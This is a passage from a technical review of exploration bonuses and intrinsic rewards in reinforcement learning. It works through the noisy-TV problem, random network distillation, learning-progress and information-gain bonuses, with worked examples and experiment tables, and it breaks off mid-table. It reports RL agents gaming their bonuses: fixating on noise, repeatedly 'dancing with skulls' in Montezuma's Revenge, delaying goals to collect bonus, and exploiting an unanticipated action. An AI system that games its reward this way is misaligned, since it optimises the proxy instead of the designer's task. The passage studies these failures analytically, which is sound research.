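Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, give a general account of these assumptions. They start from a learner that does not know which environment it is in and has a prior, a probability for each environment it might face. Its situation consists of its physical state s and its history h, which contains everything it has observed so far. V*(s, h) is the return that an ideal learner would expect from there, taking into account what it will learn later and how it will use it. If h₀ is the history before anything has happened, the value splits into two parts:

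V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀).

The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much more the learner can expect from state s because of what it has observed. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is the value of state s under the prior alone.

One example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush gives a reward of −5. A meal at the bush gives 150 in one world out of ten and nothing in the others, and the caterpillar can find out which kind of world it is in only by eating there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, eating at the weed forever has a total discounted reward of 21/0.05 = 420.

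An ideal learner tries the bush. If the food is rich, it stays, and its meals are worth 150/0.05 = 3,000. If there is none, it has wasted a step, loses 5 going back and eats at the weed from then on, for a value of −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420, or about 374. The average value on arrival at the bush is therefore 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 = 637. The value of setting out from the weed is 0.95 × 637 − 5 = 600, well above the 420 from staying there.

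The value of opportunity is therefore 600 at the weed and 637 at the bush. If the caterpillar is at the weed and knows the bush is rich, its situation is worth 0.95 × 3,000 − 5 = 2,845, so the value of its information is 2,245. If it knows the bush is empty, its situation is worth 420 and the value of its information is −180. Under this definition, bad news has a negative value even when it saves the caterpillar a pointless trip. Only the average over both cases, about 62, measures the value of finding out.

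Many common learning algorithms don't plan like this. Lidayan and colleagues describe them as picking the policy that looks best under their current beliefs, as if they would never learn anything more. A caterpillar that chooses this way compares staying at the weed (420) with moving to the bush for good (280), so it never tries the bush.

A bonus can correct this, but whether the caterpillar learns anything depends on whether the designer counts a place or a meal as "new". A one-time bonus of 150 for reaching the bush would get the caterpillar there, but it would learn nothing by arriving. It would then value eating at the bush forever at 300 and going back to the weed at 394, so it would leave without tasting anything. The same bonus for the first meal at the bush would work, because going there would be worth 280 + 0.95 × 150 = 422.5.

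Lidayan and colleagues classify bonuses and other added rewards by the mistake each one corrects. The table follows their grouping and adds, for each correction, a case where it misleads.

| The agent's mistake | Rewards that correct it | When the correction misleads |
|---|---|---|
| It undervalues information | Count bonuses, prediction error, information gain, policy entropy | The information is useless for the task |
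| It undervalues some states | Rewards for approaching a goal, reaching a subgoal or having the ball | The way to the goal first leads away from it |
| It overvalues some states | Surprise minimisation, penalties for overextending a joint | The states it avoids are harmless |
| It undervalues information and overvalues some states | Empowerment | The best policy gives up options |
| It undervalues both information and some states | Optimism bonuses, rewards for completing a subtask for the first time | The subtask isn't needed |

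The rewards in the second row have the same purpose as a potential, which acts as a starting belief about how good each state is. Empowerment belongs in two categories because the mutual information between actions and outcomes is a difference of two entropies:

I(a; s′ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′).

The first term is large when the agent tries many different actions. The second is large when it is hard to infer the agent's action from the outcome, for instance because lava has engulfed the agent and its actions have no effect. Subtracting the second term keeps the agent away from such states. Lidayan and colleagues use this to explain why Mohamed and Rezende's agents barricaded themselves against lava and hid from predators, even in a corner with little room to move.

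Surprise minimisation rewards an agent for being in situations it can predict, so it is roughly the prediction-error bonus with its sign reversed. Lidayan and colleagues give two conditions under which it helps. Unpredictable situations must be bad, as they are for a driverless car next to an erratic driver or a robot surgeon using an unreliable technique. The agent must also be unaware of this, since otherwise it would avoid them anyway. It could learn this from accidents, but in the real world those would be harmful.

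In a safe environment, a penalty for surprise can leave the agent staring at a blank wall, because the wall is perfectly predictable. Lidayan and colleagues also imagine a driverless taxi in a city where Times Square is a safe and popular destination. If the penalty covers everything the cameras record, the changing advertisements make Times Square look dangerous and the taxi takes detours around it. They suggest penalising only surprises that could cause an accident, such as the movements of other vehicles, but the designer then has to know which surprises are dangerous.

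The split into two values is an identity, since it adds and subtracts the same term, so it can't show that a bonus is well chosen. Whether a bonus is well chosen depends on the prior. A designer who could write down the true prior and compute with it could calculate the best way to explore and wouldn't need a bonus. The split is still useful for identifying what a bonus assumes. It also explains why rewarding surprise can be right in some environments and penalizing it can be right in others.

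### How much people rely on such assumptions

Designers can easily overlook their own assumptions because people bring so many to any new environment. For example, Forbes and colleagues' counter tracks the key, and anyone who has used a key would think to do that. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps players. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways, each removing a familiar cue but keeping the rules and the shortest route the same.

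Each version had 120 players, recruited online, and nobody played more than once. The researchers asked them to finish as quickly as possible but didn't tell them the goal.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
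| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| As above, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |

Nearly all players of the original game picked up the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Players took even longer when the blocks were hidden among decoys, and Dubey and colleagues conclude that the general idea that distinct objects are worth visiting matters more than knowing what a key is for. When they removed all these cues at once, the average rose to 20 minutes and 40 deaths. So many players quit this version that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the average may therefore understate how hard it was.

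To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to process visually, Dubey and colleagues trained an agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on similar versions of a smaller game and averaged five successful runs. Three of the changes made no significant difference to the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when platforms and ladders no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image. The agent's designers had brought in the assumption that things that look the same behave the same by using this network, even though nobody had written it into the bonus.

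The same knowledge can also make a player do worse. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning the bonus instead

If designers are bad at noticing their own assumptions, a natural reply is to let a computer find the bonus. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set this up as the optimal reward problem. The designer specifies a learning agent, a distribution P of environments and a measure of success. The solution is the reward that makes the agent most successful by that measure when it learns from it:

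r* = argmax over r of E[task return of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from P].

The best reward for learning need not be the task reward, because real agents have limited time, memory and data. Singh and colleagues searched a space of rewards exhaustively and found many that beat the task reward, even on simple problems. The designer's assumptions can enter the formula through the choice of P, the agent and the space of rewards to search.

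Exhaustive search is too slow for large problems. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a gradient method that runs while the agent is learning. A neural network with parameters η computes the intrinsic reward from the agent's observation and action. The agent plays an episode and adjusts its policy parameters from θ to θ′ to increase the sum of task reward and intrinsic reward. The method then estimates how a small change in η would have changed θ′, and how that would have changed the task return J:

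∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′.

It moves η in the direction that increases J, so the intrinsic reward is trained only to improve the task return.

Agents with the learned reward beat the same agents without it on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than ten percent on nine. They also beat agents given a bonus for staying alive on all but two games. The comparison favours the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues tried several settings for each game and reported the best, while the plain agents used default settings. On five robot tasks where the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, the learned reward improved performance on four and reduced it on one.

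This method doesn't need a collection of training tasks, and its network can represent a very wide range of rewards. But it has to receive task reward before it can learn. If the agent has always scored zero, the estimate of ∇_θ′ J is zero and η never changes. *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2022) therefore combines a learned reward with a count bonus in a method called ExploRS. The paper analyses a simplified learner in a corridor, with the reward n₁ steps to the right of the start and a dead end n₂ steps to the left. The table gives its bounds for n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40, the size used in the paper's experiments.

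| Added reward | Steps to learn the best policy | With n₁ = 20, n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁−1), on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁−1), on average | at least 524,288 |
| Count bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

Learning the reward doesn't improve the bound without the count bonus, but the count bonus brings back the designer's choices. ExploRS requires a function ψ that determines which states count as the same, a maximum size for the bonus and a number that scales it. Learning the reward can also go wrong when the environment contains decoy rewards. When Devidze and colleagues put a small reward of 0.01 at the wrong end of the corridor, three methods that learned a reward without a count bonus could fail or settle on a worse policy. In a harder task, where the agent first had to pick the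 right key, decoys made all three do worse than no added reward. One of the three was an adapted version of Zheng and colleagues' method, so the original might have done better.

The alternative is to learn the reward on other tasks, where success is easier. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), the algorithm learns a reward over many agent lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with a new task and a newly initialised agent, and the algorithm adjusts the reward to increase what agents achieve over a whole lifetime. The task distribution is an input to the algorithm, so the designer now makes the assumption about which environments matter by choosing the training tasks.

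*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) studies agents that need no bonus. A policy with memory, trained on many related tasks, can learn to explore from the task reward alone, because exploring early in a new task leads to more reward later. The paper connects this ability to recurring structure in the tasks, and a designer again has to supply that structure. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, warns that what an agent learns across many tasks (meta-learning) can harm its adaptation to tasks outside the training distribution.

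### A test on an unseen task

There is some evidence that learned rewards carry over to new problems. Metoyer (2026) recounts in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* that rewards learned over many lifetimes have worked for other kinds of agents and under changed dynamics, and that a search over small programs found two curiosity algorithms that matched or beat published ones in quite different domains. Metoyer then tested whether a reward found by search works on a task not used in the search.

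The searches covered rewards built from four events in MiniGrid: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and toggling a door or box. Three numbers per event set the size of its bonus, how much each occurrence reduced the bonus, and how fast the bonus recovered. An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 settings of these twelve numbers on two training tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup. Metoyer took one reward from each search and trained 20 new agents with each on KeyCorridor, a map with several doors where the agent has to find a key in a side room. The scores are success rates averaged over all of training.

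| Added reward | KeyCorridor (unseen) | Runs that solved KeyCorridor | UnlockPickup (training task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 | 0.003 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0 of 20 | 0.006 |
| From random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 | 0.294 |
| From evolutionary search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 | 0.349 |
| Designed by hand | 0.768 | 20 of 20 | 0.073 |

The rewards from both searches carried over to the new task, where they did much better than an ordinary novelty bonus. The hand-designed reward did best there, but its KeyCorridor version used knowledge of the task. It rewarded exploring, but the only object it rewarded picking up was a key, and the only door it rewarded opening was the one locked at the start. On UnlockPickup, where it used general events, it did badly. Metoyer suggests that the reward from the evolutionary search covered only the first door an agent opened, so in KeyCorridor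 it was used up before the agent reached the locked door. This is untested. The hand-designed reward also differed in that its bonus for opening the door recovered over time, so its advantage may not be due to the choice of events alone.

The designer had also done part of the search's work beforehand by choosing the four events. Metoyer estimates that a setting may need to get only four yes-or-no choices right: a positive bonus for pickups, a positive bonus for toggles, and no return of either bonus within an episode. A random setting gets all four right one time in sixteen, so about seven of the 120 random settings would have done so. That would explain why random search did about as well as the evolutionary method on the training tasks.

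Metoyer also retrained agents with the evolved reward on a version of DoorKey in which an action that normally did nothing satisfied all four needs at once and gave the full reward. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached with no added reward. The search had never included such an action, so it could not select rewards that would withstand one. Metoyer recommends searching on tasks that differ more in structure and adding any exploits the designer can anticipate, but this still relies on the designer to think of those exploits.

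## Bonuses that pay for experience which teaches nothing

A prediction-error bonus is based on the assumption that an agent predicts badly only what it hasn't learned yet. The assumption fails when the environment contains randomness, because some outcomes stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them. The agent can keep collecting the bonus from a single source of randomness while learning nothing, which is known as the noisy TV problem.

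### Two kinds of prediction error

Suppose an agent can look at two screens, each with a single pixel that is white (1) or black (0). The first screen always shows white. The second screen's color is set by a fair coin toss before every look. The agent doesn't know either rule. After N looks at a screen, k of them white, it predicts a value of (k + 1)/(N + 2) for the next look, which starts at 1/2 and approaches the share of white it has seen. The bonus is the squared error of this prediction.

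| Looks so far | Expected bonus, fixed screen | Expected bonus, random screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.278 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.270 |
| 98 | 0.0001 | 0.252 |

The two screens are equally interesting at first. The bonus for the fixed screen then disappears, while the bonus for the random one never falls below 0.25. The reason is that an expected squared error has two parts:

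expected error = variance of the outcome + (prediction − true average)².

The second part, called epistemic, comes from ignorance and shrinks as the agent learns. The first part, called aleatoric, comes from the randomness itself and remains even when the agent knows the coin is fair. A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for the sum of the two. An agent that watches the fixed screen forever collects less than 0.65 in total, but with γ = 0.99 the random screen is worth at least 25.

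*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) proves that when an agent chooses among options of uncertain value and observes them through noise, the correct exploration bonus never rises with the amount of noise. An agent with clean observations can imitate one with noisy observations by adding noise to its own, but not vice versa, so noisier observations can't make an option more worth exploring.

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward for curiosity. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this reward was soon found to attract agents to noise. Schmidhuber's first remedy, also from 1991, was to reward errors that shrink over time.

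### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward. Agents using inverse-dynamics features, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, collected more game reward than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Noise caused no visible problems in any of the games, so the researchers built an environment where it would cause them.

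The first experiment used a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The only task reward was 1, for reaching the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They tested two versions of the bonus, one based on predicting inverse-dynamics features and the other on predicting the output of a fixed random network. The television drastically slowed learning with both, but some agents still reached the goal consistently after enough training. This is a weaker effect than the "irresistible attraction" described in the thought experiment.

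Inverse-dynamics features were meant to filter out this kind of noise. The encoder ignores leaves in the breeze because their movement doesn't help identify the agent's action. But when the agent holds the remote control, a new picture on the screen is evidence that it pressed the button. The inverse model can use that evidence, so training pushes the encoder to represent the picture. The agent still can't predict which picture will come next.

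Two months later, a game did produce the effect without an added television. In the paper that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues compared it with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, keeping the rest of the method the same. Their Atari games had "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the prediction bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, this randomness in the controls made it impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent across, and the two rooms look quite different, so the error stayed high. The agent scored 400 points, against 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

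According to the large-scale study, an agent will treat even a deterministic outcome as random if its model is too simple to predict the outcome or if it can't see what the outcome depends on. For example, a sequence of pictures produced by a fixed rule that the agent's network can't represent would attract the agent just as static does.

### What random network distillation removes and what it leaves

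Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in what the network has to predict, a model that lacks the information or capacity to predict it, and an optimiser that fails to find the best available model. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND eliminates the second and third but not the fourth. Its target is the output of a fixed network, which is always the same for the same image and which the predicting network is capable of representing.

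This solves the problem at the room boundary because the agent only has to reproduce the fixed network's output for the room it sees, not predict which room it will be in, and it has seen both rooms many times. Static is different because RND gives each frame a definite target output but leaves the frames themselves random, so each one is an image the agent has never seen before.

Tests with actual noise support this. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a 3D maze where the agent carries the television with it and can watch at any time. The highest RND bonuses in an episode came from watching television. Only a version of RND with an added memory of past surprises did better than an agent without a bonus, and the difference was small (0.90 to 0.85). In a grid with a noisy room, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an RND agent spent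 roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a given goal. The RND agent also covered 91% of the states, against 36% for the other agent, but this overstates how well it explored because the count of states included the different values of the noise. The noise reduced the success rate modestly, by about 11% for RND and 8% for the other method.

RND can fail in a related way even without noise. Burda and colleagues found that once their agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They tentatively suggest that because such moments are hard to reach and survive, they remain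 rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones, so the predictor network keeps predicting them poorly.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a version of the noisy TV problem. The result is similar, since the agent keeps earning a bonus for something it has effectively finished exploring. But if the tentative explanation is right, the cause is different, because the error comes from a shortage of data, which is exactly what RND is supposed to reward. In that case, a remedy that only removes the effect of randomness would not stop the behavior.

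The researchers found this behaviour by watching the agent play. They could not have found it from the score alone, because the agent started dancing only after it had stopped finding new rewards. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues know of only a handful of papers that check the effects of intrinsic rewards by looking at behaviour.

### A test of what an agent's experience can replace

These experiments don't show how much of the problem comes from the learning algorithm and how much from the reward itself. Viteri and colleagues separate the two by asking what a perfect optimiser of each reward would do. They also need a way to compare how well policies explore without relying on any of the rewards under study.

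Their main example is a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent can't know in advance, or never rings. At startup the agent chooses permanently between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. If it plays, it gets no report, but the display stays on and shows a digit and a colour after every button press. The digit depends on the button and the colour on a coin toss. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. In both modes the agent hears the alarm if it rings.

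To compare two policies, the researchers ask whether the record collected under one can stand in for the record that the other would have produced. A decoder takes the first record and, with the help of random numbers, turns it into an imitation of the second. It doesn't know which possible world it is in, so the same decoder must work in all of them. The error is

δ = min over decoders of [max over worlds of the distance between the imitated and the real records],

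where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. If one policy's records can imitate another's to any desired accuracy after enough time, and the reverse is false, then the first policy explores strictly better.

An inspecting agent can imitate a playing one by copying the alarm signals from its own record and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. The playing agent can't imitate the inspecting one, because its record doesn't determine the inspection report. After a million ticks without an alarm, its record is the same whether the alarm will ring on the next tick or never, but the inspection report would differ. A decoder that reports "it will ring" with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first case and p in the second, so its worst-case error is lowest, at 1/2, when it guesses at random. Waiting longer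 doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later still. For a policy that inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

### Which rewards favour playing

Three of the rewards that designers use for exploration are highest for an agent that skips the inspection.

The first is a pseudo-count bonus. The machine produces four different observation labels, and in this example the bonus for a label the agent has already seen n times is 1/√(n + 1). After an inspection, all but at most two observations are zeros, so an agent that inspects can earn at most about 16.6 over 64 observations. An agent that keeps pressing one play button sees a steady mixture of labels and earns about 23. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any period of 64 observations or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection.

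Predictive surprise gives a reward of −log₂ q for an observation to which the agent had given probability q. Both choices give 2 bits at startup, because the inspecting agent receives its report along with a random colour and the playing agent receives one of four equally likely labels. After that, the active display gives 1 bit at every second step for a coin toss, and the dark display gives nothing. With γ = 0.99, those coin tosses are worth about 50 bits. The agent that skipped the report also gets at least as much reward from the alarm signals, since it knows less about what to expect. Surprise therefore favours playing at every discount factor below 1.

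An empowerment reward also favors keeping the display over inspecting, but for a different reason. It measures how much influence the agent keeps. With the display on, the agent's choice of button determines the digit, which gives it 1 bit of influence. If it inspects, it loses the display and has no influence. In three small separate environments, Viteri and colleagues find similar losses for rewards based on the entropy of actions and transitions, the entropy of the states visited, and the acquisition of distinguishable skills.

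Information gain does better. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the alarm never rings, 1/4 that it rings at the first alarm tick, 1/8 at the second, and so on, for a total of 2 bits of uncertainty. The agent gets some of those bits immediately by inspecting, so inspection is the best choice for any finite period and any discount factor below 1. If the agent sums its gains over unlimited time without discounting, all policies tie at 2 bits. After ten silent alarm ticks, a playing agent already puts the chance of a future alarm at about 1 in 1,000, and it gradually removes the remaining uncertainty by waiting.

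| Reward | How it is added up | Best choice in the alarm example |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | Any period of 64 observations or more | Play |
| Pseudo-count | Unlimited total or long-run average | All tie |
| Predictive surprise | Discounted | Play |
| Empowerment | Discounted or long-run average | Play |
| Information gain | Any finite period, or discounted | Inspect |
| Information gain | Unlimited total | All tie |

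How much this matters depends on whether we require the imitation to work in every world. If the error were averaged over the agent's starting beliefs instead, a playing agent could wait a long time, report "never" if it had heard nothing, and almost always be right. Given unlimited waiting, inspecting and playing would then count as equally informative, so an agent that chose to play would learn later but lose nothing permanently. The strict requirement makes sense for someone who needs to rely on the answer whichever world is real, but it is harder to justify if very late alarms are negligible.

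### Four bits at once or three in stages

Another example from the same study doesn't depend on how the error is averaged. There are sixteen equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One initial action reveals all four bits immediately. The other reveals the first three, one per step, and permanently loses the fourth. An agent that takes the second action can only guess the missing bit, so its error is 1/2.

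The study compares four rewards for a change in the agent's beliefs. Besides information gain, there is the Brier reward, which adds up the squared changes in the probabilities of the worlds. The absolute reward adds up the sizes of the changes, and the Hellinger reward adds up the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. Without discounting, they pay:

| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
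|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The last row is easy to check. When the agent learns everything at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen each fall from 1/16 to 0, so the reward is 15/16 + 15/16, or about 1.88. When it learns one bit, half of the remaining worlds double in probability and the other half drop to zero, so the reward is always 1. Three such steps give a total of 3. No single change of beliefs can give more than 2, so an agent can get more reward by learning in several steps, even if it learns less.

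Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this because their expected rewards telescope, like the rewards from a potential. Each expected information gain is a fall in uncertainty, from 4 bits to 3, then 2, then 1, so the total depends only on the starting and final amounts. The other two rewards measure the length of the path. Both favour inspection in the alarm example, so a designer who tested them only there would not discover the problem.

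Viteri and colleagues also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent's prior gives each of them some probability, a strictly better explorer always has higher total information gain. For the general case, they construct a score that is a weighted sum of imitation errors over a list of target records. This score increases with every strict improvement, but they give two simple worlds in which no program could compute such a score for every computable policy.

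The evidence that this score would help in practice is thin. In a planning exercise with 22 small sets of worlds, minimising the average imitation error over three steps gave better results on four-step targets than the Brier reward in 18 sets, with two ties and two losses. But the researchers designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with sixteen targets had produced no wins over Brier. The analysis also concerns only exact optimisers, so it shows what each reward encourages rather than what an agent trained on it will do. A learning agent may never find the policy that maximises its reward, and it may pick up useful evidence along the way that the final policy would not collect.

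### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to pay for the improvement in a prediction instead of its error. In the simplest form, the agent measures its error on an observation, trains on that observation, measures the error again, and receives the difference:

F = error before training − error after training.

This bonus still rewards noise, although the obvious argument for it is that nobody can improve at predicting static. The agent measures its error before and after an update on the same observation, and training on any observation, even noise, moves the prediction towards it. On the random screen from the earlier example, after 98 looks, updating the estimate reduces the error on the latest pixel by about 0.005. On the fixed screen, it reduces the error by 0.000002. The bonus is therefore about 2,500 times as large for the random screen, although it shrinks as the agent's updates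 become smaller.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive a better baseline. They start from a bonus that pays for improvement on everything the agent has visited so far, which would be far too expensive to compute. Without discounting, the sum telescopes. Each visit ends up contributing its error at the time of the visit minus the error that will be left on it when training ends. This suggests the bonus

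F = current error − error that no further training would remove.

For the random screen, the second term is 0.25, so after 98 observations the bonus is about 0.0025 instead of 0.252. The agent isn't given this minimum error, so a second network learns to predict it from the errors that remain after each update. Bhaskara and Wang call this network a critic, although it estimates error rather than return.

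They tested the method on a 30 × 30 grid. Every cell in one half had a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and every cell in the other half showed a new random picture at each visit. The agent started at the edge of the noisy half and moved for 35,000 steps. They measured success by how well its model predicted the fixed pictures at the end, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Final error on the fixed pictures |
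|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND on the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| The same bonus with the true floor supplied | 1.74 |

Guessing 1/2 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agents rewarded for raw error learned essentially nothing about the fixed half. One-step progress did worse than random movement. RND's result depended entirely on its input, so the choice of what counts as new was again decisive. The count bonus depended on visits, not pictures, so attraction to noise can't fully explain its poor result. Random movement was a strong competitor because the grid had no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested the method on anything larger.

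The method works only if the critic learns how hard something is to predict before the model learns to predict it. On the grid, the critic did this, coming within 5% of the true floor for the noisy cells by step 400. If the critic sets the floor too low, the bonus stays high, so the agent returns and the new data corrects the estimate. Setting the floor too high is more dangerous. If something difficult but learnable looks like noise at first, its bonus vanishes and the agent has no incentive to return and collect the data that would correct the estimate.

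Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network as well, but for a different comparison. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, updates the agent's model in rounds. The second network learns what error the previous round's model would be expected to make in a given situation, and the bonus is

F = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model.

The agent computes the bonus before it trains on the new observation, so it isn't rewarded for memorising noise. On static, the previous and current models predict equally badly, so the bonus averages zero.

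Hou and colleagues prove that this bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and, under a further condition, that the bonus is zero exactly when the gain is zero. These results don't establish their claim that the bonus is a monotone indicator of information gain, because the lower bound allows a large bonus to accompany a small gain. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise of constant size, which doesn't describe the static in their experiments.

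The experiments are more persuasive. In one, agents explored the states of a simulated car in a valley, with task rewards at only three randomly placed points. The noisy version had an extra action that froze the car and returned random numbers as the observation. The table gives the share of 100 regions that the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
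| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least to noise, but it reduced exploration somewhat when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also well within the variation between runs. In a 3D maze with 2,176 states, it visited the most states in both noisy versions (1,434 with a wall of static, and 1,340 when standing still produced random photographs) and came a close second in the clean one. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. Hou and colleagues thus have evidence from images and games that Curiosity-Critic still lacks. Their method needs a stock of recorded errors before it can give any reward, and a second network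 to estimate how large the error should be from the situation and the action.

Compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its stored data, can't always distinguish informative observations from random ones on its own. Viteri and colleagues give an example in which one button reveals an unknown bit about the world and another returns a random bit, and every later observation repeats the first. The two kinds of record look the same. A compressor without advance information about which button is informative can't consistently favour it, and in one of the two possible wirings, a policy that presses the wrong button gets the highest possible score. To recognise an informative observation, the agent needs some idea of what it could be informative about.

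### Paying for information

Information gain incorporates that idea because it is defined over a set of possible models of the environment. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* identifies the relevant quantity as the mutual information between the model's parameters and the next observation. This measures only the uncertainty that data can remove, so an agent that is sure a coin is fair expects to gain no information from another toss.

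The difficulty is that a large neural network has far too many possible settings for the agent to track its beliefs about all of them. Methods such as VIME therefore use approximations, which Hou and colleagues consider hard to scale to images. A substitute that needs less computation is to train several models on the same data and reward the agent when their predictions differ. On static, the models all learn to predict the same average grey, so the bonus disappears. In an unfamiliar room, their predictions differ. This method requires the models to differ where data is missing and to have seen enough noise to settle on its average. The agent also has to train and run all of them.

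*CIG* (2026), short for conditional information gain, corrects a form of double counting in this approach. An earlier method, Plan2Explore, plans ahead with a learned model and adds up the disagreement among a set of models at each imagined step. If a plan passes the same unfamiliar object five times, it collects the bonus five times, although the first look would provide most of the information. CIG uses the same set of models but counts at each step only the information that earlier steps would not have revealed.

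Neither version has the kind of guarantee that exists for simple count bonuses in small environments. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that information-gain and disagreement bonuses in deep reinforcement learning have no regret guarantee, which is a proven limit on how much task reward the agent loses while it learns.

An information-gain bonus also rewards any knowledge, whether or not it helps with the task. If the television in the maze played the same thousand hours of film in a fixed order instead of static, every scene would be learnable. An agent with a perfect information-gain bonus could watch for a long time, learning throughout, before it had any reason to look for the goal.

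## How a bonus can make a worse policy the best-paid one

An exploration bonus can fail even if the agent learns perfectly, because the policy that maximises R + βF may not be the best one for the task. When it isn't, more training only brings the agent closer to a suboptimal policy.

### The price of waiting

Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. It can go there now, or first stay on its square for t steps, for instance by turning left and right. Waiting lowers the discounted value of the goal from 1 to γᵗ, but the agent collects a bonus in the meantime. In the DoorKey experiments of Forbes and colleagues, the bonus for a square was α divided by the number of steps the agent had spent there in the current episode, with α doing the job of β. If that number is n, counting the present step, waiting pays when

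1 − γᵗ < Σ γᵏ · α/(n + k + 1), summed over k = 0, 1, …, t − 1.

The left side is the loss from reaching the goal late, and the right side is the discounted bonus from waiting. For one step of waiting, the condition is 1 − γ < α/(n + 1). The table shows this condition for the three settings Forbes and colleagues tested, along with the average episode length after training.

| α | γ | Cost of waiting one step | Waiting pays if | Steps without bonus | Steps with bonus |
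|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.010 | never | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.005 | n is at most 2 | task not learned | 60.5 |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.005 | n is at most 3 | task not learned | 62.0 |

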